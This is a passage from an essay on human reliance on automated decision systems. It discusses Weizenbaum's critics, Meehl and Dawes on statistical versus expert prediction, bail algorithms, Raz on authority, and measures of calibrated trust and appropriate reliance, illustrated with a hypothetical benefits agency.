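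Immunity to change causes a further problem for public bodies, one that Rosenberg came close to noticing. She suggested that people should probably not modify a system that wasn't designed to be modified, and gave the US Social Security computer system as an example. But legislatures often change benefit law. If the agency follows her advice, it can't apply a new law until it has a program that supports it. Otherwise, someone has to alter a program that nobody fully understands, and any mistakes affect claimants.

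Kuipers answered part of this. He took Weizenbaum to fear that programmers with no understanding of theory would produce intelligent programs, and he thought this very unlikely because the problems of intelligence were too hard to solve without a deep theory. Language models are strong evidence against his view. Their developers train them on huge quantities of text, and they write essays and computer code, although nobody first had to work out a theory of how people do either. Even in 1976, Kuipers's answer missed the point about patchworks, since Weizenbaum was complaining about programs that the Pentagon already used, whether or not anyone would have called them intelligent.

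Bruce Buchanan of Stanford had helped to build Dendral, a program Weizenbaum had held up as a model. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he agreed with Weizenbaum that programs are hard to understand and that managers had handed some of their responsibility to technology. But he thought that competent managers and doctors learn a tool's scope and limits before they use it, and remain able and willing to override it. He wanted researchers to help by building programs that could show how they reached an answer, and that users could question about their assumptions.

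Learning a tool's limits is much easier than learning how it works. The photographers who override automatic exposure in snow don't need to know anything about the camera's circuits. This is a good answer to both Weizenbaum and Rosenberg when a program stays the same, because users can learn from experience where it fails. It is a weaker answer when the program is a patchwork, because its limits change with every fix. Even a manager who understands the software's limits well cannot override it for long if nobody on her staff can do the work in its place.

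### How a choice becomes a necessity

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum granted that once an organisation has built a computer into enough of its vital parts, it cannot remove the computer without wrecking itself. He thought this was close to a tautology. He wanted readers to notice that the organisation had managed without the computer before, and that by adopting it, the organisation may have made a commitment it could not undo.

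A hypothetical benefits agency in 1965 has rules so complicated that its clerks are falling behind. It could hire more clerks, ask the legislature to simplify the rules, or hand the work to local offices, but it buys a computer instead. Since no clerk now has to apply the rules by hand, nobody objects when the rules multiply. Ten years later, no group of clerks could apply them, and the agency truthfully tells visitors that it could not operate without its computer.

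Weizenbaum wrote, in a passage from his book quoted by The New Republic, that computers arrived in time "to entrench and stabilize social and political structures" that people might otherwise have rebuilt or allowed to collapse. People who say that computers arrived just in time to save institutions from being overwhelmed are treating a dependence that developed after computers were adopted as if it had existed beforehand. Weizenbaum therefore regarded the computer as a conservative force, at a time when most people were calling it revolutionary.

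Rosenberg found an admission of the same kind from Kemeny. Kemeny praised the computer system that kept Dartmouth's many thousands of accounts accurately, but conceded that it had also helped to create the complexity that people could no longer manage without a computer. The American agency that needs models to pick out suspect Medicare and Medicaid claims may be in a similar position. Weizenbaum would have asked whether anyone would have designed a programme with so many claims to check if there had been no computer to check them.

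Adopting a computer can also change the work itself. When designers built a system for the Bank of America in the late 1960s, they found that the bank had no complete set of rules for its work. Staff had been settling unusual transactions case by case and could consider a customer's circumstances. A program needs rules, so the bank had to write some, which unintentionally discouraged these more personal decisions. Rosenberg counts this as a loss, but it may not have been one for everyone. Informal leniency can easily go to the customers a manager happens to like, and a written rule at least gives the others something to cite.

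Weizenbaum feared that such systems would outlive the people who chose them. Since people can add to them but cannot easily alter or abandon them, each generation would pass on a larger system than it had received. Human knowledge does not accumulate like this, because people die and their successors have to learn it afresh and drop some of it. In a world that ran on such systems, the facts might have been determined "long ago", with nobody able to reconsider them.

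Dependence alone is a weak objection to computers. Hospitals also depend on electricity and sewers, and nobody thinks they should have avoided them for that reason. To show that dependence on computers is worse, Weizenbaum has to add either that institutions cannot correct the systems they depend on or that they gave up something better. The first claim comes from his argument that programs become patchworks nobody understands, so it fails for programs that people do understand. The second relies on a guess about what would have happened without computers. An overburdened agency in 1965 might have simplified its rules, but it might also have hired 5,000 more clerks and made claimants wait for months.

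Weizenbaum also exaggerated when he wrote that people cannot abandon these systems. Organisations do replace old computer systems, usually at great expense and often badly. More accurately, a system becomes harder to abandon with every year of use, and the people who originally chose it did not have to deal with that difficulty. Experiments and case histories, which Weizenbaum did not have, are needed to determine whether a loss of human skill is part of the difficulty.

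Weizenbaum's reviewers said little about this argument. John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, published a hostile review called *An Unreasonable Book* (1976). Weizenbaum's reply, *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), goes through the five main points that McCarthy found in the book, and dependence is not among them. Nor is it among the seven points in Kuipers's notes. Buchanan touched on dependence when he said that competent managers keep the ability to override a program, but he did not explain how an institution keeps that ability once it has reorganised itself around the program.

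### ELIZA and the readiness to believe

An institution can become dependent on a computer even when everyone understands what the computer can do, but Weizenbaum also thought people were easily fooled. In the 1972 essay, he wrote that most of the harm computers could do depended more on the properties people attributed to them than on what they could be made to do.

Weizenbaum's best-known evidence came from ELIZA, a program he released in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist, often by turning the user's remarks into questions. A user who typed that they were unhappy, for example, would get a question about why. According to The New Republic, his secretary had seen him create the program, yet soon after she began to use it she asked him to leave the room for privacy.

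This anecdote is about one person, and wanting privacy is weak evidence that someone believes a program understands them. People write diaries in private without thinking that the paper understands them. The reaction of Weizenbaum's colleagues is stronger evidence, because they knew how computers worked and had no personal confession to protect, yet some of them predicted that programs like ELIZA would provide cheap therapy for everyone.

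ELIZA was a simple program, not a patchwork, and Weizenbaum understood all of it and was willing to explain it. If people still attributed understanding to it, then making programs comprehensible, as Rosenberg and Buchanan both wanted, will not be enough to stop people from overestimating them.

### Tasks to keep from computers however capable they become

The prospect of automated therapy also prompted Weizenbaum's moral argument, which has a cautious version and a bold one. The cautious version is that people should not, for now, give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody knows how to make a computer wise. This objection would no longer hold if someone built a wise computer. The bold version is that people should not hand over certain tasks even to a computer that could do them well.

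McCarthy read the book as saying that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum denied this in his reply, citing a passage in the book where he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could in principle attain. He claimed that a computer acquires its knowledge of the world through a history unlike any person's, so its intelligence, however great, would always be alien to a certain range of human affairs.

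According to The New Republic, Weizenbaum unambiguously rejected the idea that human thought is entirely computable. Writing in The New York Review of Books in 1983, he still called it "absurd" to expect computers to cover the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. Both claims limit the subjects a machine's intelligence can reach, but not how intelligent it could be about the rest.

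McCarthy disputed that a different history makes a mind alien. He cited people who are deaf and blind, who come to see the world in a surprisingly similar way to other people despite their very different experience. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks understanding people requires the usual senses. It is a weaker reply to Weizenbaum, because people who are deaf and blind have still been children, have human bodies and expect to die, while a computer shares none of this with anyone.

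Weizenbaum and McCarthy disagreed most sharply about therapy. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy could not see any objection to a machine that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and that one must ask what is lost in the cure. He accepted that a surgeon needs some detachment from the patient in order to cut. But he thought nobody should lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, and he feared that therapy from a computer would necessarily do so. He believed the resulting view of what it means to be human would do more harm to the culture than it could bear.

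Weizenbaum's comparison with lobotomy assumes what he needed to prove. A surgeon can see what a lobotomy has done to a patient, whereas the harm of computer therapy was a prediction, which Weizenbaum presented as a belief that others might not share. Patients can also say how the therapy affected them. The New Republic quotes a post by OpenAI's head of safety, who had talked to ChatGPT about stress and felt "heard & warm". One post by an employee of the company proves very little, but she does not sound as if she felt like an object. Weizenbaum could reply that ELIZA's users were charmed too, but then it is hard to see what a patient could say that would count against him.

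Buchanan set out Weizenbaum's moral argument as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of experience that language cannot describe. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of people and empathy with them. Buchanan thought the second premise might be true, but that the argument depended on what the first one meant. He offered voting as a counterexample, because an election treats each voter as an anonymous unit and voters are better off for it.

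The example matters for automated decisions because much of what people want from a public office is anonymity of this sort. A benefits claimant may prefer an officer who looks only at her income to one who considers her as a whole person, with her accent and her untidy flat. Weizenbaum's remarks about surgeons suggest that he would have agreed up to a point. If so, his principle forbids only treatment that leads people to think of themselves as objects, and it's not obvious that a benefits decision does that, whether a person or a computer makes it.

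Buchanan also objected to a passage on genetic research in which Weizenbaum asked why anyone should have to explain the obligation to exempt life from being treated as an object. Buchanan called this irrational, since the public cannot make informed decisions about research if scientists will not give their reasons. The position is also awkward for Weizenbaum because in 1972 he had objected that the Pentagon's systems gave people nothing to agree or disagree with, and a prohibition whose reasons nobody needs to state has the same defect. McCarthy made a related objection to the book's remark that people who know who they are need not ask what they should do. He found it menacing because he thought it would take a priesthood to apply it. Weizenbaum protested that he meant the opposite, that nobody needs experts to tell them what is right. But an agency still has to act when people's consciences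 disagree about whether a computer may decide a claim.

Kuipers suggested a way to keep much of Weizenbaum's conclusion without his moral premise. He expected an enormous cultural gulf between people and any intelligent computer. Social scientists can say how much culture a judge or a psychiatrist has to share with the people they deal with, and a computer that shares too little is unsuitable for the job, just as a newly arrived foreign judge would be. Kuipers called this a technical judgement, which has the advantage that people can investigate it. For Weizenbaum it would have conceded too much, because a technical judgement has to change when the gulf narrows. Computers that have learned from most of what people have written share a good deal more culture with them than the computers of 1976 did.

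Buchanan's account of competence is the best reply to the argument about incomprehensible programs, provided that the programs change slowly enough for people to learn their limits. McCarthy objected only to the moral argument and did not address the other two. None of the three critics denied that a person should be held responsible for what a machine does.

### Individual justice

Later writers have looked for a version of the moral argument that depends less on conscience and applies more directly to decisions about people. The computer scientist Reuben Binns gives one of the clearest in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). He starts from individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with previous cases or generalising from them. A machine-learning model can only generalise from previous cases, so however accurate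 it is, it treats the claimant as a member of a group of people with similar data. If individual justice matters, someone has to use human judgement, which gives human oversight a purpose besides catching errors.

Binns's appeal to individual justice improves on Weizenbaum's case because it doesn't require anyone to say what a whole person is or to predict what computers will do to the culture. It also explains why a claimant might feel wronged by a correct decision. Suppose that 83 of every 100 people with her pattern of transfers are hiding wages, and that she is one of them. The flag is correct, but it rests on what people like her tend to do, and nobody has yet looked at what she did herself. Binns recognises that individual justice is not all that matters and that it can conflict with other aims, such as treating similar people consistently.

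The weakest point is the assumption that people judge without generalising. When the officer reads "loan" beside each transfer and believes it, she relies on what she knows about bank statements and people who label their payments. If she distrusts the claimant's story because it sounds rehearsed, she is comparing it with other stories. If she set aside everything she had learned from earlier cases, she would not know how to judge this one.

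A defender of Binns could say that people generalise differently. An officer can notice a fact that nobody foresaw and decide that the usual pattern does not apply, whereas a scoring formula can use only the facts its designers chose to record. But the difference is smaller between an officer and a language model that can read the whole file, including the word "loan", and it may keep shrinking. The argument then depends on how good the machines are, which the bold version of Weizenbaum's argument was meant to avoid.

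The other defence is that claimants are owed a person's attention whether or not it improves the decision. This would remain true however much computers improved. But it would also be an objection to much of what people do without computers, since an officer with forty claims to clear by the evening is not giving any claimant much attention.

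## The case for following the machine

A claimant gains little from attention that leads to a worse decision. While Wiener was warning about machines, psychologists were already counting how often human experts were wrong.

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared mechanical prediction, in which the same data always produce the same answer, with clinical prediction, in which an expert forms a judgement informally. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, stresses how narrow the comparison was. Meehl considered only questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole, and he assumed that the expert and the formula had the same information. He left open-ended questions to clinicians and allowed that a clinician might be needed to gather the information, for example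 by recording what a patient's expression showed.

The earliest study that Meehl found dates from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the parole board of Illinois. Burgess chose 21 factors, such as a man's age and whether he had held a job, and gave each prisoner a point for every favourable one. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime. Of the 25 men with fewer than five points, 19 did. Burgess compared his method with two prison psychiatrists. When it predicted that a man would keep to his parole, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. When it predicted a violation, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", whereas Burgess's method classified everyone.

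Meehl described a dozen other studies, and researchers kept adding to them. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. By one count, it did substantially better in 63 studies, experts did substantially better in 8, and the two performed about equally in the other 65. Other analyses of the same studies found that as few as a third clearly favoured formulas. Experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, which people who distrust formulas tend to ask for.

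In nearly half of these studies, experts and formulas performed about equally well, so an expert who ignores a formula often does no harm. But equal performance is also a reason to use the formula, because it costs less per case. Even a modest average gain in accuracy matters over many cases. If a formula gets 66 cases in 100 right and an expert gets 60, an agency that decides 10,000 claims by expert judgement makes 600 extra mistakes, and no one can identify which claimants were affected.

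### Why even crude rules do well

The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked how good the formula has to be. In his best-known example, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students at the University of Oregon correlated .19 with the ratings teachers gave them some years later, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none. Dawes then tried a formula that combined an exam score, college grades and how selective the student's college had been. With weights fitted to half of the students, the formula's predictions for the rest correlated .38 with the teachers' ratings. When he put the three measures on a common scale and added them up with equal weights, the correlation was .48.

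The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students because its rating scale changed from year to year, so relying on that figure alone would be unwise. But Dawes found the same pattern in four other comparisons. Besides equal weights, he tried random weights, keeping only the direction of each factor (better grades always counted in a student's favour). He also tried formulas that imitated a human judge. To make one, researchers estimate from a judge's past predictions how much weight she gave each factor, and use those weights to predict in her place.

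| Prediction | Average judge | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in psychiatric patients | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Student grades, judged by students in Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Student grades, judged by students in Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Teachers' later ratings in Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
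| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

A formula that imitates a judge can outperform her because it applies her opinion the same way every time. A judge who thinks grades matter twice as much as the exam will not apply that opinion evenly to a hundred files. She may give grades more weight after reading a brilliant transcript and less when she is tired. Earlier researchers, including Dawes, had thought that such formulas worked because they captured the judge's expertise without her inconsistency. But random weights did about as well as the judges' own, which casts doubt on this explanation. The judges' choice of weights seems to have added little beyond showing which factors count for or against a person.

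The exact weights matter so little because different weights give similar rankings. Suppose two unrelated factors, X and Y, are measured on the same scale. One person scores everyone by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y. Their scores have a correlation of .80, even though they disagree about which factor is more important. Better weights can still help. In the psychiatric example, fitted weights reached .46, against .34 for equal weights. But Dawes estimated that fitted weights need 15 or 20 past cases per factor to outperform equal weights.

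Experts are still useful. Dawes thought they were good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they found. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that used their recorded observations did. In a benefits office, this would mean asking the officer to record whether a transfer on the statement has an innocent explanation, then using a points formula to combine that answer with the rest.

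### Scoring by averages

Recht argues that rules win almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average success. Let x stand for everything the file records about a claimant, and let q be the share of claimants with the same x who are hiding income. Any prediction p carries a penalty, S(p, 1) if the claimant was hiding income and S(p, 0) if not. The average penalty for this group is then

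q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

The p that minimizes the average penalty for a group depends only on q and the choice of penalty, so it is the same for everyone in the group. The average penalty for all claimants is the average of the group penalties, weighted by group size. The best policy is therefore a mechanical rule that finds the best p for each group and applies it to every member.

If 83 of every 100 claimants with a certain pattern are hiding income, a rule that flags them all is right 83 times. An officer who knows this figure might flag 83 and clear 17, hoping to pick out the innocent ones. If nothing in the data distinguishes the innocent claimants from the rest, she will be right about 72 times.

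But "almost by definition" is a slight overstatement. The best rule depends on q for future claimants, which nobody knows, so an agency has to estimate q from past cases. The formula it buys may, as Recht acknowledges, use the wrong factors or too few cases, and an expert may well beat a bad formula. The derivation also assumes the officer knows nothing beyond x. It explains why experts find it hard to beat a good formula, but only comparisons like those of Meehl and Grove can show how good the formulas have been.

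### Judges, doctors and newer machines

In most of these studies, little depended on the predictions. Bail is a harder test, because American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the decision depends on what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In their simulation, releasing defendants starting with those at lowest predicted risk either reduced crime by about a quarter with no more people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by about 42% with no more crime. For New York, "crime" mainly meant failing to appear in court, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under state law. The results were similar in a national dataset.

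These figures are harder to establish than they look, because when a judge jails a man whom the algorithm would release, nobody can check what he would have done if released. Assuming that he would have behaved like released defendants with a similar record could be wrong, since the judge may have jailed him for something seen in court but not in the record, such as a threat to a witness.

The researchers got around this problem by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others, although they see similar defendants. Suppose that a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100 and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, let the algorithm choose ten more to jail, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. The outcomes for all 90 are on record because the lenient judge released them. The algorithm's group still had better outcomes. This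 check works only for people whom some judge was willing to release, and it assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at judging defendants. The evidence that the algorithm did better is therefore stronger than the estimate of how much better it did.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, much as Dawes had modelled his judges. They concluded that a key problem was that judges treated noise as information. Mullainathan, one of the study's economists, describes judges releasing many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones, and the same judge treating similar cases differently from one day to the next. This is a strong objection to treating human discretion as the safe choice, since a low-risk defendant can spend months in jail because of a judge's mood.

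Some newer systems also decide what to look for, a task Dawes assumed would stay with people. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), researchers at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. Each began with a short description of a patient, and the doctor or AI system then had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. The AI system, built around OpenAI's o3 model, was right in about 80% of cases. Twenty-one British and American doctors, who tried some of the same cases, averaged 20%. The gap would probably be much smaller in ordinary practice, because the doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books, and journals publish such cases because they are unusual. But the study does suggest that machines can sometimes take on the task of gathering information.

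Nearly all these comparisons test an expert working alone against a machine working alone, so they show what people would lose by ignoring the machine altogether. In most offices that use a decision aid, the expert sees the machine's answer and sometimes departs from it, and these comparisons don't directly test that arrangement.

### Putting one's own judgement aside

A philosophical argument about authority also applies to machines. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz held that accepting an authority means letting its instruction replace one's own assessment of the reasons behind it, rather than adding the instruction to those reasons. Raz called such instructions pre-emptive reasons, and thought people should accept them when they would do better by following the authority than by following their own assessment. Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief in *Epistemic Authority*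 (2012). Both had human authorities in mind, and their accounts involve more than accuracy. But the part about accuracy requires only a source with a better record than one's own, which can be a machine.

Suppose the benefits software is right about 90% of claims, the officer alone would be right about 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 34 claims in 100, and the software will be right about 27 of those. If she follows her own view in half of the disagreements, chosen no better than at random, she will be right about 80 claims in 100, compared with 90 if she always followed the software. Although she is right about most claims, overriding the software improves her results only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides.

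This is the best argument for deference, but it is less conclusive when the answer is a number. Suppose the task is to estimate a claimant's monthly income, and the software is typically off by £100 and the officer by £200. If their errors are unrelated, an average that gives the officer's estimate a weight of one fifth is typically off by only £89, which is better than the software alone, because her estimate still contains some information. A less reliable person can therefore improve accuracy by counting her own view, as long as she doesn't count it too much. If she gives the two estimates equal weight, the typical error rises to £112.

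A defender of mechanical prediction can accept all this. The agency could ask the officer for her estimate before she sees the software's, then have the software combine the two, giving hers a fixed weight based on its past accuracy. Many officers would dislike this because it uses their judgement without letting them decide, but their dislike is not evidence that they would decide better.

### The broken leg

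Meehl himself supplied the standard counterexample. A statistical table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table, because it doesn't account for broken legs and this one will keep him at home.

Raz left room for such cases by distinguishing clear mistakes from large ones. Someone who adds up thirty numbers may be wrong by thousands, and nobody will notice without redoing the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, however small the error. Recognising a clear mistake does not require a person to be better at the task than the authority. The officer who finds the word "loan" beside every transfer can see the software's mistake because she knows that a loan repayment is not a wage, even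 if the software is better than she is at detecting fraud in general.

The broken-leg case shows that a good track record is not enough by itself to justify following the machine. A person must also have no decisive fact that the machine lacks, and she can hardly know this without opening the file. The case does not refute the argument for deference, because that argument applies only when a person cannot tell that the source has made a mistake.

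An expert may say that this case is different, as with the broken leg, or that she feels surer than usual. Meehl replied that we should count how often she is right when she says so, and ignore her if the table still does better in those cases. He wrote in the last line of his book, which Recht quotes, that "always the actuary will have the final word".

Defenders of formulas think that an expert's overrides would usually introduce more errors than they correct, because experts rarely have a decisive fact that the formula missed but easily imagine that they do. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 flags are right. The officer finds a decisive document in 20 of the wrong ones and overrides them. She also overrides 60 others because the claimant sounded sincere, and if sincerity tells her nothing, 54 of those flags were right. She has corrected 26 errors and introduced 54. Had she overridden only the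 20, the office would have made 920 right decisions. With all 80 overrides, it makes 872, fewer than the 900 it would have made if she had never intervened.

Several things keep people from noticing when a formula predicts better than they do. Dawes points out that they remember the exceptions they got right, especially those that defied a formula. They may also make their own predictions come true, as when a waiter who expects a poor tip serves the table badly and gets one. But a formula's mistakes are easy to see. Dawes says that a hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made "obvious errors", although he knew of no one who had found a clinician who did better. Algorithm aversion may have contributed to that decision.

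Dawes also made a moral argument, that choosing a less accurate method because it feels more humane is "cheating the people we serve." A young woman he overheard at a fair thought it "horribly unfair" that a psychology department had rejected her on mere numbers, without an interview. He replied that the department would not have learned what she was like from an interview either, whereas her grades reflected years of work. And a department that makes an exception for an applicant with low scores has to turn away someone with higher scores, who might have turned out to be just as talented if anyone had looked as closely. This argument works well against Weizenbaum where places are limited, but less well for benefits, where believing one claimant's explanation does not take money from the next.

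The sensible response to the arithmetic is to restrict the reasons for overriding the machine without banning overrides. An agency could let officers override a flag if they can point to a document that explains the transfers, but not because of a feeling about the claimant. It could then count how often each kind of reason turned out to be right and adjust the list of permitted reasons. This applies Meehl's proposal, and it depends on someone finding out later which overrides were correct.

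### When a good record misleads

A track record describes past cases, and the world may have changed since. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because they become outdated, whereas medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they lose their value within years. In benefits, a new law or a new way of paying wages could make a formula outdated overnight. Experts' experience goes out of date too, but an officer who hears that the rules have changed can act on it the same day, while a formula built on last year's cases stays the same until someone rebuilds it. The argument for deference therefore requires a recent record on similar cases, which many offices will not have.

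A formula can also accurately predict the wrong thing. The bail study counts a defendant's failure to appear in court as a bad outcome, but a judge may care more about preventing violence or treating racial groups fairly. If so, the algorithm may appear to outperform judges partly because the study scored them on only one of their goals. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledged this problem and warned that predicting an outcome is only part of making a decision. Recht calls the general problem "metrical determinism", because whoever chooses how to score decisions has in effect chosen the best procedure.

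Critics complained that grades and diagnoses are shallow things to predict. Dawes replied that they had had 25 years to find a deeper outcome on which experts beat formulas, and had not produced one. That is a good reply to people who believe experts see further into the future, but it does not help an agency whose records are distorted. If investigators have always looked hardest at single mothers, they will have found more fraud among them, and software trained on those findings will flag single mothers more often. An officer who follows every flag may then score very well against the agency's records, while fraud that nobody looked for goes uncounted.

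## The case for matching reliance to reliability

Human factors researchers study how people work with equipment, as a pilot does with an autopilot. They want people to follow a machine as far as it is reliable for the task at hand, which could mean always, never or only in certain cases.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the field much of its vocabulary. They defined "use" as operators choosing to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is relying on automation too much, roughly what is meant by over-reliance, and "disuse" is neglecting it, roughly under-reliance. "Abuse" happens earlier, when designers and managers automate a task without considering how this will affect people's performance, leaving operators with whatever the machine doesn't do.

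Suppose the benefits agency buys its fraud software, doubles each officer's caseload to pay for it, and tells officers to check the flags. That is abuse, and it will probably lead to misuse, because the officers won't have time to read bank statements. An officer who then stops a payment over a repaid loan has made a mistake, but her managers created the conditions for it.

Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often forget how rare a problem is when they set the sensitivity of the alarm that detects it. If 1 claim in 100 is fraudulent, and the software flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones, it will flag 90 fraudulent and 990 honest claims out of 10,000, so eleven of every twelve flags will be false. An officer who starts ignoring the flags will miss some fraud, but her distrust is understandable.

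### Three ways for trust to miss its target

Lee and See defined calibration as the overall match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust.

An officer's trust can match a system's average reliability and still be wrong for particular kinds of output. Suppose half of the flags concern undeclared wages and are right 95% of the time, while the other half concern transfers between relatives and are right 60% of the time. An officer who expects any flag to be right about 78% of the time is well calibrated overall, but she trusts the wage flags too little and the transfer flags too much. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks functional specificity, because it attaches to the whole system instead of its parts. If she does distinguish the two kinds of flag, but expects 80% from one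 and 75% from the other, her trust has poor resolution, because a large difference in capability makes only a small difference to her trust. Trust can also have temporal specificity, which means that it changes as the system's reliability changes. If an update breaks the wage check, her trust in wage flags should fall immediately and recover once someone fixes the check.

Lee and See advised engineers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust". Making people generally more suspicious would be as misguided as making them generally more trusting. In one experiment they describe, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, though they say this needs more research.

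They also found that trust depends most on a machine's worst behaviour, not its average performance. A bad start lowers trust even after the machine improves, and a small fault with unpredictable results can damage trust more than a large but constant one. That last reaction is often sensible. If the software overstates every income by £50, the officer can subtract £50, but she can't correct an error that might be £5 in either direction.

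### Measuring reliance case by case

Since people may rely on machines they distrust, researchers also need to measure what people do. The simplest method is to count how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice. But an officer who stops a flagged payment might have stopped it even without the flag.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise their decision. They count only the cases in which person and machine initially disagree and one of them is right. This gives two measures:

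Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ (switches to right advice + refusals of right advice)

Relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ (refusals of wrong advice + switches to wrong advice)

In a hypothetical example of 100 claims, an officer working alone would be right about 70, and the software would be right about 85.

| Before she sees the advice | Claims | Switches to the software's answer | Keeps her own answer |
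|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 60 | – | 60 |
| She is wrong, the software is right | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| She is right, the software is wrong | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Both are wrong | 5 | – | 5 |

Her relative AI reliance is 20/25, or 0.80, and her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. An officer who always switched would score 1 and 0, and one who never switched would score 0 and 1. A single number for reliance would not show the difference between the two measures. Her final decisions are right in 60 + 20 + 4 = 84 cases, which is 14 more than she would have got right alone but one fewer than the software.

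Both measures exclude the five claims on which she and the software made the same mistake. This is a weakness because research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* indicates that people may examine an AI system's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. The software could therefore be making her more confident in her errors without changing either score.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of 22 experimental papers, found that ten judged reliance by the advice and the final decision, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a "dominance" approach, which examines how far technology pulls people towards better or worse decisions. If someone starts with a wrong answer and switches to right advice, this counts as "appropriate reliance" under the first approach, "correct AI reliance"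 under the second and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third. In the invented claims, the officer over-relied 11 times if the shared mistakes count and 6 times if they don't, so two laboratories could report different rates of over-reliance from identical behaviour.

In 20 of the 22 papers, participants made their own decision before seeing the machine's, but Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that in many real settings nobody does this. The benefits officer, for example, sees the red label before she reads anything. People who commit themselves first may also stick to their first guess. Most of the papers tested novices, seven used a simulated AI system, and few followed people long enough to see their reliance change. The measures also assume that each case has a right answer, which is often untrue of text from a language model.

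### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

It is hard to say whether the officer in the table relies on the software too much. She would have done better to follow it every time, which suggests under-reliance. But she abandoned a right answer to follow wrong advice six times and refused right advice only five times, which suggests over-reliance.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found the same contradiction in published research. They resolved it by separating how often people follow the machine from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the machine when the two disagree. The officer did so in 26 of 35 disagreements, or 74%.

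They compare the officer with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the file and both answers, and who knows how likely each answer is to be right. If the files always contain enough evidence to tell who is right, the rational decision-maker would follow the software in 25 of the 35 disagreements and end with 95 right decisions. If required to follow it 26 times, as the officer did, he would accept all 25 right answers and one wrong one, and end with 94 right decisions.

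The officer therefore loses 95 − 94 = 1 decision by following the software slightly too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She loses another 94 − 84 = 10 by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by what perfect selection would add over the better of person and machine alone. Here that is 95 − 85 = 10 decisions, so her reliance loss is 0.1 and her discrimination loss is 1.0. She needs help telling bad flags from good ones more than a warning to trust the software less, which would do almost nothing for her.

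The distinction between how often people follow advice and when they follow it affects how experiments should be read. Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explaining the AI's answers did not improve results further, and the researchers suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

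In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. The AI system was so much better at this than the participants that even a rational decision-maker using its predictions would have gained very little by also considering the participants' opinions. An experiment like this can show whether people defer to a better judge, but it can hardly show whether people and machines do better together than either does alone.

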